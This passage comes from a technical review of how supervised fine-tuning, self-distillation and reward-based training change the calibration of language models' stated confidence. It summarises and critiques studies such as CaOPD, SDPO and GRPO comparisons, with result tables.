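| Maths, after CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 |
| General questions, before | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
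| General questions, after CalibSFT | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |

On maths, which it was trained on, the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely (lower ECE) and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably (higher AUROC). On general questions, the model became less confident overall. Its ECE improved, but its AUROC fell slightly.

The averages don't show that calibration got worse on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model was right about 94% of the time both before and after CalibSFT, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Overconfidence can't account for more than about 0.05 of that, so the model must have expressed far too much doubt about answers that were nearly all right. This may be because the even spread of labels made the average confidence in the training data about 50%. If so, the model had partly copied how often doubt appeared in its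 data, as models do when they imitate an expert.

### What a hedge means to the reader

A model whose hedges perfectly match its uncertainty can still mislead if readers interpret the same hedge differently. Tao and colleagues give the example of "I believe the answer is apple", which one reader might reasonably take as 30% confidence and another as 70%.

They also collected 50,000 ratings from online workers, five for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. To remove careless ratings, they kept only those within one standard deviation of the average among workers who had followed the instructions reliably. If everyone's ratings had followed the same bell curve, about 68% would have been kept, but only 26% were. Careless work probably explains much of this, but real disagreement about the wording would look the same in the data.

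Researchers often have a language model turn hedges into numbers, which adds another source of error. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate sentences directly, its ratings were typically about 14 points away from the average human rating on a 100-point scale. A small model they trained on human ratings was about 7 points off. Both figures come from sentences for which the human ratings that remained after filtering agreed fairly well, so ambiguous hedges would probably give larger errors. Eikema and colleagues also used GPT-5, to judge decisiveness, but their tuned models used a short list of standard phrases, and GPT-5's ranking of 100 answers agreed closely with the researchers' own ranking.

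Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat a hedge's meaning as the distribution of probabilities that readers assign to it. Two phrases might both average 60%, even though readers disagree much more about one of them. Their method rewrites a model's answers without changing the model itself. It estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects the average using a curve fitted to past right and wrong answers, and looks up hedges with a similar average and spread. Another language model then rewrites the answer with those hedges.

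Yeh and colleagues report improvements of up to 58% in calibration on questions like those used to fit the curve. They used language models in place of human readers to build the list of hedges, so they don't have direct evidence of how people would read the rewritten answers. The spread assigned to each phrase shows how much those models' ratings varied.

### Consistent errors

Sample consistency can't detect an error the model makes every time, so Faithful Uncertainty Tuning will train a model to call such an answer "certain". Eikema and colleagues accept this and argue that earlier training or retrieval should make answers correct, while fine-tuning for faithfulness should only teach the model to express the uncertainty it already has.

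How much this matters depends on how far a model's consistency exceeds its accuracy. On the dataset used for tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model's hedges corresponded to an average confidence of about 29%, taking the middle of each hedge's range, and 22% of its answers were right. Consistency was therefore a reasonable guide to accuracy on average, although many confident errors could have been offset by excessive doubt about other answers. The gap may be wider for models whose answers vary little after reward-based training.

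Labels based on correctness can fix some of these errors. If GPT-3 gave stable but wrong answers to most sums of one type, Lin and colleagues' labels would teach it to state low confidence on that type, while labels based on consistency would teach it to state high confidence. Correctness labels help only when the errors share a feature the model can detect. The model may be unable to distinguish a single false belief about one composer from a true one.

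In their multiple-choice experiment, Xi and colleagues asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the average confidence from every source was still between 0.65 and 0.89. The probe averaged 0.67 even though it was trained on whether answers were correct, and the student trained on its scores didn't detect these errors either. Changing the label from consistency to correctness would not have prevented this overconfidence.

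Developers can produce consistency labels even for questions nobody has answered yet. But "certain" in the output of a model trained on these labels means only that the model would give the same answer if asked again. Someone who needs to know whether the answer is true still has to check it against another source.

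## What happens when the teacher has evidence that the student lacks?

A teacher that has seen the answer to a question has good reason to sound certain, but its confidence is a poor guide for a student that hasn't. Self-distillation makes this easy to study because the same language model plays both roles. It gets the question with a solution or feedback when it is the teacher, and only the question when it is the student. In experiments, students trained this way became more accurate but mostly stayed badly overconfident. The overconfidence shrank when researchers replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate.

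### One model in both roles

The student first writes an answer. At each position, the teacher reads the same words so far, plus the extra evidence, and assigns its own probabilities to the next token. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

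Here *x* is the question, *z* the extra evidence and *y* the student's answer. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. With the student's distribution first, it penalises the student most for giving substantial probability to tokens to which the teacher gives almost none. Suppose the student is equally likely to write "0.6" or "1.0" as its confidence, while the teacher gives them probabilities of 5% and 95%. The loss at that token is 0.83, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities are also 5% and 95%.

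This is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on text the student wrote. Imitation fine-tuning instead uses fixed answers from a demonstrator. On-policy distillation corrects the student's own mistakes, but the student still copies the teacher, and the loss doesn't measure whether the student's stated confidence was justified.

Self-distillation also isolates the information gap better than ordinary imitation can. A human expert differs from the model in stored facts, reasoning ability and writing habits, as well as in what they have seen. Here the teacher and student share the same weights, or nearly the same when the teacher uses a running average of the student's recent weights. The main difference between them is *z*, which plays the part of the hidden information *h* in Gao's argument. (In Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation,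 the teacher was a frozen copy with no extra information.)

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) studied how this training affects stated confidence, using two existing methods. SDFT puts an expert's demonstration in the teacher's prompt. SDPO has the model attempt each question several times, uses an automatic check to find a successful attempt, and adds it to the teacher's prompt.

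The effect of seeing the solution is harder to isolate for stated confidence than for the answer itself. In the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the demonstration ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher may therefore state high confidence partly because it is copying that number, not only because it has seen the solution.

### Three propositions about informed teachers

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions. *R* is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student's success rate on a question *x* is μ(*x*) = P(*R* = 1 | *x*), and the success rate given the evidence *z* as well is μ<sub>T</sub>(*x*, *z*) = P(*R* = 1 | *x*, *z*).

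Proposition 1 concerns evidence that carries some information about whether the answer is right. No rule that uses only the question can then reproduce μ<sub>T</sub> exactly. The rule with the smallest squared error predicts the average over the possible evidence, which equals the student's own success rate:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_T(x,z) \mid x\right] = \mu(x)$$

Suppose the teacher's evidence implies a 90% chance of a right answer half the time and a 30% chance the other half. A student that can't see the evidence does best by predicting 60% every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 relative to the teacher's probabilities.

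On its own, this result is reassuring, because a student that learned the average would be calibrated. Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss prevents the student from learning the average because it compares student and teacher one example at a time. But the updates from many examples combine, much as they do in imitation fine-tuning. If the teacher stated 90% in half the examples and 30% in the other half, the student would learn to state each about half the time, for an average of 60%.

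Proposition 3 explains the overconfidence better. Developers don't show the teacher a random mix of evidence. They choose correct solutions and successful attempts, so the proposition assumes that the evidence never lowers the average success rate on a question and raises it on some questions. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)\right] > 0$$

If the chosen evidence always raises the teacher's success rate to 90%, the student learns to state about 90% confidence while getting only 60% of its answers right. The proof of Proposition 3 does little more than average this assumption over all questions. The assumption also breaks the equality in Proposition 1, which holds only if the evidence appears as often as it would naturally. Propositions 1 and 3 therefore can't both describe the same training data, and SDFT and SDPO fit Proposition 3.

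Proposition 2 is about entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. With *A* for the reasoning and answer, it uses the identity

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

The last term is the information that the evidence gives about *A*. In the earlier example of a bridge with ten equally plausible designers, the entropy of the name falls from 3.3 bits to zero once the prompt identifies the designer.

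This proves that the teacher's probabilities are more concentrated, but not that the student's must become so. Suppose there are ten bridges that the student can't tell apart, each with a different designer. The teacher names a different person each time, so the student's best strategy is still to spread its probability over the ten names. But the teacher writes "Confidence: 1.0" for all ten bridges, and the student can copy that perfectly. The student's stated confidence rises while its choice of name stays uncertain, the same mismatch that ordinary imitation produced between firm wording and an uncertain name.

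### Did the overconfidence grow?

Zhang and colleagues trained two released models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The tasks were four-option chemistry questions and tool use, where the model has to choose the right call to a piece of software. After each answer, the model wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The overconfidence gap in the table is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

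| Model and task | Mean confidence, before → after SDFT | Accuracy, before → after SDFT | Gap, before → after SDFT | Gap after SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.897 → 0.972 | 31.0% → 49.1% | 58.7 → 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 → 0.996 | 64.7% → 67.6% | 32.4 → 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 0.831 → 0.882 | 33.8% → 45.2% | 49.3 → 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 0.911 → 0.981 | 54.4% → 67.6% | 36.7 → 30.5 | 30.5 |

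In these figures, mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed every time. That doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that self-distillation systematically worsens overconfidence. It better supports the weaker claim that self-distillation doesn't fix overconfidence. The gap narrowed by a large amount only once, when SDPO raised Qwen's accuracy in chemistry to 80.6%, and even then its mean confidence was still above 0.9.

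There is some evidence that SDFT does harm on tasks the model wasn't trained on. When models were trained on one task and tested on the other, the gap widened in all four cases, by less than a point in three of them and by about 8 points for Olmo in chemistry.

SDFT also changed how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but not consistently. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. This is AUROC without the half credit for ties, so a model that always states a confidence of 1.0 scores zero. SDFT lowered Qwen's score on tool use from 0.396 to 0.085, because nearly every answer had the same very high confidence. Qwen's score in chemistry rose from 0.307 to 0.387. Olmo's score fell in chemistry and rose on tool use. The tool-use accuracies before and after SDFT are all consistent with a test of 68 tasks.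 Each task would be worth about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences on tool use mean little.

The researchers also tested 12 released models on the chemistry questions and found that most were overconfident. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated an average confidence of 1.000 and got 56.7% right. The researchers call this pattern a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", but the most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the best calibrated. Its average confidence was 0.838 and its accuracy was 83.8%. The comparison can't show which part of each model's training made it overconfident.

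### Replacing the teacher's confidence

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CaOPD, short for calibration-aware on-policy distillation. It lets the teacher guide the reasoning and the answer but replaces its confidence with the student's measured success rate. The student attempts each question *K* times without the evidence, and an automatic check marks the attempts:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

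If six of eight attempts are right, the confidence is 0.75. CaOPD replaces the stated confidence with this number in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt, then applies the usual loss. With 0.75 in its prompt, the teacher gives a high probability to writing 0.75, and the student learns to match that. Because the confidence comes after the reasoning, the change barely affects how the teacher supervises the reasoning. CaOPD repeats the measurement during training as the student improves.

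With a single attempt per question, the label can only be 0 or 1. The researchers found that models trained with four attempts or fewer stayed overconfident, while eight attempts worked about as well as larger numbers. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so it needs only the extra checking, while SDFT also has to generate the attempts.

The confidence describes the student's own reliability, as did the labels Lin, Hilton and Evans gave GPT-3, but CaOPD measures that reliability for each question instead of for a whole type of problem. A right and a wrong answer to the same question still get the same label. The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracies, shows the Brier score of a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

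| Method, model and task | Accuracy, without → with CaOPD | Gap, without → with CaOPD | Brier score, without → with CaOPD | Brier score of a fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT, Qwen, chemistry | 49.1% → 50.0% | 48.1 → −11.8 | 0.477 → 0.281 | 0.250 |
| SDFT, Qwen, tool use | 67.6% → 70.6% | 32.0 → −0.7 | 0.320 → 0.242 | 0.208 |
| SDFT, Olmo, chemistry | 45.2% → 44.8% | 43.0 → 8.1 | 0.423 → 0.260 | 0.247 |
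| SDFT, Olmo, tool use | 67.6% → 72.1% | 30.5 → 17.0 | 0.303 → 0.186 | 0.201 |
| SDPO, Qwen, chemistry | 80.6% → 80.3% | 12.9 → −3.3 | 0.177 → 0.134 | 0.158 |
| SDPO, Qwen, tool use | 66.2% → 70.9% | 31.1 → −5.7 | 0.303 → 0.164 | 0.206 |
| SDPO, Olmo, chemistry | 63.0% → 64.0% | 31.9 → 22.7 | 0.281 → 0.210 | 0.230 |
| SDPO, Olmo, tool use | 68.0% → 67.6% | 30.5 → 11.0 | 0.308 → 0.197 | 0.219 |

CaOPD brought confidence closer to accuracy in every case and hardly affected accuracy itself. RLCR, a reward-based method that also scores stated confidence, left Qwen about 15 points less accurate in chemistry than CaOPD with SDPO did. With SDPO, all four CaOPD models also had better Brier scores than they would have had by stating the same confidence every time, so their stated confidence was informative about individual answers. With SDFT, only one of the four did better than that fixed confidence.

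Some models trained with CaOPD became underconfident. After SDFT with CaOPD, Qwen's mean confidence in chemistry was 0.382, although half its answers were right. Its ECE was 0.266, more than twice the 0.118 gap between its accuracy and mean confidence, so it must have been overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. After training with CaOPD on chemistry and then on tool use, Olmo got 67.6% of the tool tasks right, but its mean confidence was 0.427. Its Brier score was 0.331, worse than the 0.294 of the overconfident model that had the same training without CaOPD.

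After CaOPD, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters is right about 58% of the time, but its confidence averages about 0.3, nearly 30 points too low. Zhang and colleagues cite this low average as a sign that this model also reflects its own limits, but a system that passed every low-confidence answer to a larger model would pass on many that were already correct.

The CaOPD paper also claims that its method teaches a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into stated confidence. After CaOPD training on tool use, Qwen had an ECE of 0.358 on the chemistry test, compared with 0.599 after ordinary SDFT. But its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no more often (0.348 against 0.353), so it had become less confident without getting better at telling which answers were right. When Qwen trained on chemistry and took the tool-use test, its mean confidence was 0.954 at an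 accuracy of 64.7%, almost the same as before any training. These results give little support to the claim of a general skill.

In one published example where CaOPD worked, the SDFT and CaOPD Qwen models were asked to retrieve Proverbs 18:24 from a Bible service. Both added optional settings that the reference answer left out, so both calls counted as wrong. The SDFT model stated a confidence of 1.00 and the CaOPD model 0.10. A developer could use the low number to stop the call and ask a person to check it.

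CaOPD normally needs an automatic way to check answers. A variant instead counts how often the student's attempts agree with the answer the teacher gives after seeing the evidence. For Qwen with SDFT, switching to this variant raised the ECE only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 in chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use. The variant also avoids one weakness of sample consistency, since eight identical wrong attempts get a confidence of 0 if the teacher's answer is right.

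### Fewer doubts in the reasoning

The teacher's evidence can affect the student's reasoning as well as its final confidence. A model that reasons step by step often writes "wait" or "maybe" and then checks an earlier step. A teacher that has seen the solution has less to check, so a student that copies it may stop checking its own steps.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this on 100 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B usually got wrong. They gave the model different amounts of help and counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

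| What the model saw besides the problem | Average score | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its step-by-step thinking | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model had written after seeing the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the thinking | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain only part of the drop, because the model also used doubt words at a lower rate: about 5 per thousand tokens with the full solution, compared with about 14 without help.

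Kim and colleagues then compared models trained with SDPO to models trained with GRPO, a common reward-based method. In chemistry, SDPO shortened the responses and improved accuracy quickly. Earlier work they cite also found shorter, more accurate responses in other sciences, tool use and programming. In mathematics, SDPO also shortened the responses but reduced accuracy. When the teacher saw full solutions, the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, fell by roughly 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The loss from SDPO was smaller when the teacher saw solutions without the thinking.

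The researchers attribute the difference between subjects to how much variety the model has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. The maths set has 14,000 varied problems, and the tests contain different ones. To check this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 of the maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO learned the training set quickly and with much shorter responses. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new competition problems, it did worse than the original model at every training-set size, and worst with the smallest sets. Terse, confident reasoning therefore seems to work only on familiar problems.

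CaOPD wouldn't fix this, because it replaces only the number at the end and leaves the teacher's supervision of the reasoning almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also tested it only on chemistry and tool use, where earlier work had found that SDPO improved accuracy.

### Do the words themselves matter?

Some other change in the reasoning could reduce both doubt words and accuracy. Kim, Luo and colleagues tried to test the effect of the words more directly in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (March 2026). They told each of five models to solve problems without expressing doubt, rather than editing doubt out of existing solutions, and kept 800 of each model's correct solutions. They then trained each model on its own 800 solutions with ordinary imitation fine-tuning.

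| Model | AIME 2024 problems solved before, of 30 | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

All five models got worse, although every solution they trained on was correct. The largest model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. But the test had only 30 problems, so that model lost 11 correct answers, and Qwen3-14B-Base lost only two.

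The drop in the last row may also be exaggerated. The untrained model's 80.0% is the best of three results, each with different settings for sampling tokens. When it always chose the most probable token, it scored 50.0%. Kim and colleagues don't state which setting they used for the fine-tuned model. If that model also chose the most probable token, the fair comparison is between 50.0% and 43.3%, a loss of two problems.

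The experiment also doesn't include models trained on 800 of their ordinary solutions for comparison, so the loss could come from fine-tuning on any small set. The self-distillation study includes this control in a closely related experiment with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Kim and colleagues trained one copy on 800 correct solutions it had written without help, and another on 800 it had written after seeing the answer.

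| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| 800 solutions written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| 800 solutions written after seeing the answer | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on ordinary solutions changed performance little, while training on guided ones severely hurt it on all four tests. This is much stronger evidence than a single run on 30 problems. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the words of doubt, because the guided solutions were also about six times shorter (around 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000). The guided solutions may have left out steps that the model needed when it hadn't been shown the answer.

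Kim and colleagues also suppressed doubt words more directly. In one experiment, they added a penalty for these words to GRPO, even in correct solutions. The responses got shorter and the scores fell, though less than with SDPO. In another, they blocked nine such words while two larger DeepSeek models were answering, without training them further. Scores fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes wrote "hold on" or "let me verify" instead.

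The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues added doubt to failed solutions. They cut the solutions off partway through and let two Qwen3 base models continue, either directly or after a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrase didn't identify any error, but the models recovered around 15% of the failed solutions after it. Some of these would have recovered without the phrase, just from a fresh continuation. But when the cut came 90% of the way through, hardly any recovered without the phrase, and some still did with it.

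The phrase helps because the most likely continuation after "wait" is a check of the previous step. The word therefore affects what the model does next, as well as how the answer sounds. The 2023 work on student models treated such words mostly as style, and in a short chat answer they may be little more than that. But in a long solution, copying a firmer tone can also remove the checks that would have caught an error.

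Doubt can be useful without being accurate, though. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 320 moments when four reasoning models expressed doubt without having found an error. On average across the models, the reasoning was wrong only 24.4% of the time, so a reader who took each "wait" as a sign of a probable mistake would usually be wrong. Doubting too often can still help the model, because an unnecessary check only uses some extra tokens, while a missed error can lead to a wrong answer. These results are therefore about wording that guides further work, and they don't show that a "probably" in the final answer is well placed.

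Imitation can also add this kind of doubt. Kim and colleagues trained several models on LIMO, a public set of 800 solutions that contain "wait" an average of 77 times each. Qwen2.5-7B and the two larger Qwen3 base models improved quickly, with scores up to 2.6 times as high, but other models of similar size and ability got worse. Before this training, the models that improved already gave words such as "wait" a reasonable probability in these contexts, while the others gave them a very low one. A small set of demonstrations seems to strengthen a habit that the base model already has some tendency to produce, but it can harm a model that has little such tendency.

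### Passing confidence on to smaller agents

The same problem can arise when developers train a small agent to copy a large one. An agent is a model that works through many steps, such as searching, running programs and reading the results. Suppose that when a large agent reaches a certain point in a task, it finishes 90% of the time and its confidence is 90%. If a small agent copies the large one's actions and confidence but finishes only 60% of the time from the same point, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. The small agent's mistakes will also lead it into situations that the large agent rarely met.

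*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines the calibration-transfer gap as the largest miscalibration possible when a confidence estimate calibrated for the teacher is applied to the student's own sequences of steps. On-policy distillation might narrow this gap, because the student trains on situations it reaches itself. But Lin and colleagues conclude that whether calibration transfers to smaller agents is still largely untested. They found no study, among the papers they had collected by 9 July 2026, that checked a student agent's confidence against whether it later completed the whole task.

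Their own tests, which didn't involve distillation, suggest why this matters for agents. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two small open models stated an average confidence above 0.84 at the step where they made their first mistake. The agent later undid the damage in about six out of ten of these runs, but fewer than one in ten ended in success, because the agent had used up too many of its 50 steps.

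## Does supervised fine-tuning calibrate worse than reward-based training?

Two direct comparisons from 2026 found that supervised (imitation) fine-tuning calibrates models better than reward-based training does. Both studies measured confidence by the probability of a single letter or word, where the imitation loss directly favours calibration, so their results don't necessarily contradict the argument that copying an expert teaches unfounded confidence. On longer answers written by other people or models, imitation had no consistent advantage. Rewards can teach a model to state accurate confidence, but the usual right-or-wrong reward doesn't, because it favours guessing.

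### Answers of a single letter

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, fine-tuned three released Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of each of two tasks. The tasks were CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, and OpenAI Moderation, where the model labels a message safe or unsafe. The researchers also tested the models on a similar dataset that the models hadn't trained on. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter or label it chose.

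They trained one copy of each model by imitation and another with GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question (32 in this study), and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The table averages the results over the three model sizes.

| Accuracy and ECE | Before | Imitation | GRPO | GRPO with a calibration term |
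|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 0.226 | 76.3%, 0.074 | 79.8%, 0.187 | 78.4%, 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA (no training) | 86.3%, 0.123 | 86.9%, 0.046 | 91.1%, 0.077 | 92.5%, 0.030 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4%, 0.193 | 86.5%, 0.042 | 88.5%, 0.113 | 88.9%, 0.076 |
| XSTest (no training) | 79.8%, 0.189 | 83.0%, 0.090 | 84.6%, 0.153 | 85.4%, 0.103 |

GRPO's ECE is close to its error rate in every row. On OpenAI Moderation, for example, it got 11.5% of the labels wrong and had an ECE of 0.113. A model that gave every answer a probability of nearly 100% would also have an ECE close to its error rate. GRPO lowered the ECE by reducing errors, while the model's confidence hardly changed.

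The two objectives explain part of the difference in calibration. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and the answer is A for 70 of them and B for the rest. The imitation loss is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. With a reward of one point per correct answer, choosing A 70% of the time earns an average of 0.58 points per question, while always choosing A earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 70% of the time.

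The comparison is also confounded because the GRPO models reasoned before answering, while the imitation models wrote only the letter. Their datasets contain no reasoning to copy. Yaldiz and colleagues found that reasoning alone pushes the letter's probability close to 1. Before any fine-tuning, they had the models write 64 responses to each question, and the final letter had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of them. When they replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from another example that reached a different conclusion, the models switched to the new conclusion in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

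The letter's probability therefore shows how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and wrong reasoning can point to one very clearly. The experiment didn't include an imitation model that reasoned first, which might have been just as overconfident, or a GRPO model that answered directly, which might have been less so. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test set, which probably makes both methods look better than they would on new questions.

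The last column of the table shows results for a variant that removes the reward's effect on the letter and trains the letter with a separate loss. This loss pushes the letter's probability towards 100% when the model is right and pushes all the options towards equal probability when it is wrong. Accuracy stayed close to GRPO's or improved, and ECE fell on all four tests. The separate loss is the ordinary imitation loss with a target that depends on whether the model was right, so supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training can be combined.

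### Training a model to grade its own answers

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained the released Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with imitation, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). They used seven tasks. In four, the model chooses from fixed labels, and its confidence is the probability of the chosen label relative to the others. The other three, on school maths and trivia, require written answers. For these, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence.

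| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but only DPO's AUROC supports this. Both methods lowered ECE, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. A more accurate conclusion is that both methods failed to correct a model that was already overconfident, probably because of its earlier training with rewards. DPO also had a weak training signal for maths and trivia, because the rejected answer in each pair was an empty string.

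The models differed in confidence on the trivia questions without supporting documents. The researchers sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups, six of which appear below.

| Group, from least to most confident | Imitation: confidence | Imitation: right | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.12 | 5% | 0.00 | 14% |
| 4th | 0.31 | 23% | 0.00 | 30% |
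| 5th | 0.46 | 44% | 0.01 | 44% |
| 6th | 0.64 | 64% | 0.96 | 67% |
| 7th | 0.78 | 81% | 1.00 | 79% |
| 10th | 0.94 | 98% | 1.00 | 96% |

GRPO gave the model one point for correctly judging whether its own answer was right. The model therefore earns more points by saying "No" to a group of answers that are right 44% of the time and "Yes" to a group that are right 67% of the time. As expected under this reward, the GRPO model's confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 between those two groups. It still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.869 on these questions compared with 0.908 for imitation.

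A developer would notice the difference when choosing a confidence threshold. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the system looked up from 25% to only 31% with the original model, but from 2% to 84% with the imitation-trained model. With the imitation-trained model and a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

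This success depended on labels that described the model's own performance. To teach the model to grade itself, the researchers collected its answers and labelled each one correct or incorrect. They did not use an expert's doubts, and neither did Lin, Hilton and Evans when they taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic.

The model also generated the training answers for maths and trivia. For each maths problem, the researchers sampled solutions until one reached the right result, then trained the model on it. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, rose from 92.5% to 94.62%. When they trained on the dataset's original solutions instead, accuracy fell to 83.09%. They attribute the drop to a conflict between the dataset's style of reasoning and the model's own.

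Both versions used the same loss and the same source of problems, so whether imitation helps or harms can depend on who writes the answers. However, the researchers report only accuracy for the version with other people's solutions. The ECE of 0.034 comes from a model trained on its own solutions, and it might have been higher if the model had been trained on someone else's.

### Longer answers written by others

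*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested imitation on ordinary datasets of other people's answers. The tasks were translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solving maths problems (GSM8K). The study used six models, from the small BART to Qwen 2.5 14B, and twelve confidence scores calculated from token probabilities or repeated answers, which makes 216 combinations of model, dataset and score.

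Translations can be partly right, so the researchers didn't use ECE. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), is the gain in average quality from discarding the least confident answers first, compared with the gain from discarding the worst answers first:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{confidence}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

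Each AUC is the area under a curve that plots the average quality of the remaining answers as more answers are discarded. A PRR of 1 is ideal, 0 is no better than discarding at random, and a negative value is worse than random. Like AUROC, the PRR measures how well confidence ranks answers, so a model can have a high PRR and still be badly overconfident.

After fine-tuning, the PRR was lower in 112 combinations and higher in 104. In an analysis of variance over three training runs, 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were significant at the 5% level after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests, so the changes are too large to be mostly noise. The number of training examples also made a significant difference in 31 combinations, and one extra pass through the data could lower the PRR by as much as 0.29.

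The nearly even split is misleading, though, because some of the twelve scores rise with confidence and others rise with doubt, and the researchers didn't reverse the second kind. The same change can so count as both an improvement and a decline. For BART on SQuAD, the PRR rose by 0.626 for average token probability and fell by 0.638 for average token entropy, which measures nearly the same thing in the opposite direction.

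Average token probability, which doesn't need reversing, ranked answers better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset: all six on SQuAD, five of six in translation and two of six in maths. Imitation usually made the ranking worse in maths, where answers contain a chain of reasoning. Even this comparison needs caution, because some of the models weren't really attempting the task before fine-tuning.

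The study also found that token probabilities increased for most answers as training continued, whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 51% of the test answers became more confident and worse between the first pass through the data and the end of training, while only 12% became less confident and better. On some datasets, confidence was also slightly higher for test examples that resembled the training data, so part of a model's confidence can come from that resemblance.

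This study included no reward-trained models, so it can't show which kind of training calibrates better. It does show that the large improvements on single-letter answers are a poor guide to how imitation affects calibration elsewhere.

### Before, during and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, come closer to a fair comparison on long answers. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same collection of maths problems. They trained the first to imitate correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger reasoning model, the second with GRPO on its own solutions, and the third by on-policy distillation with the same larger model as its teacher.

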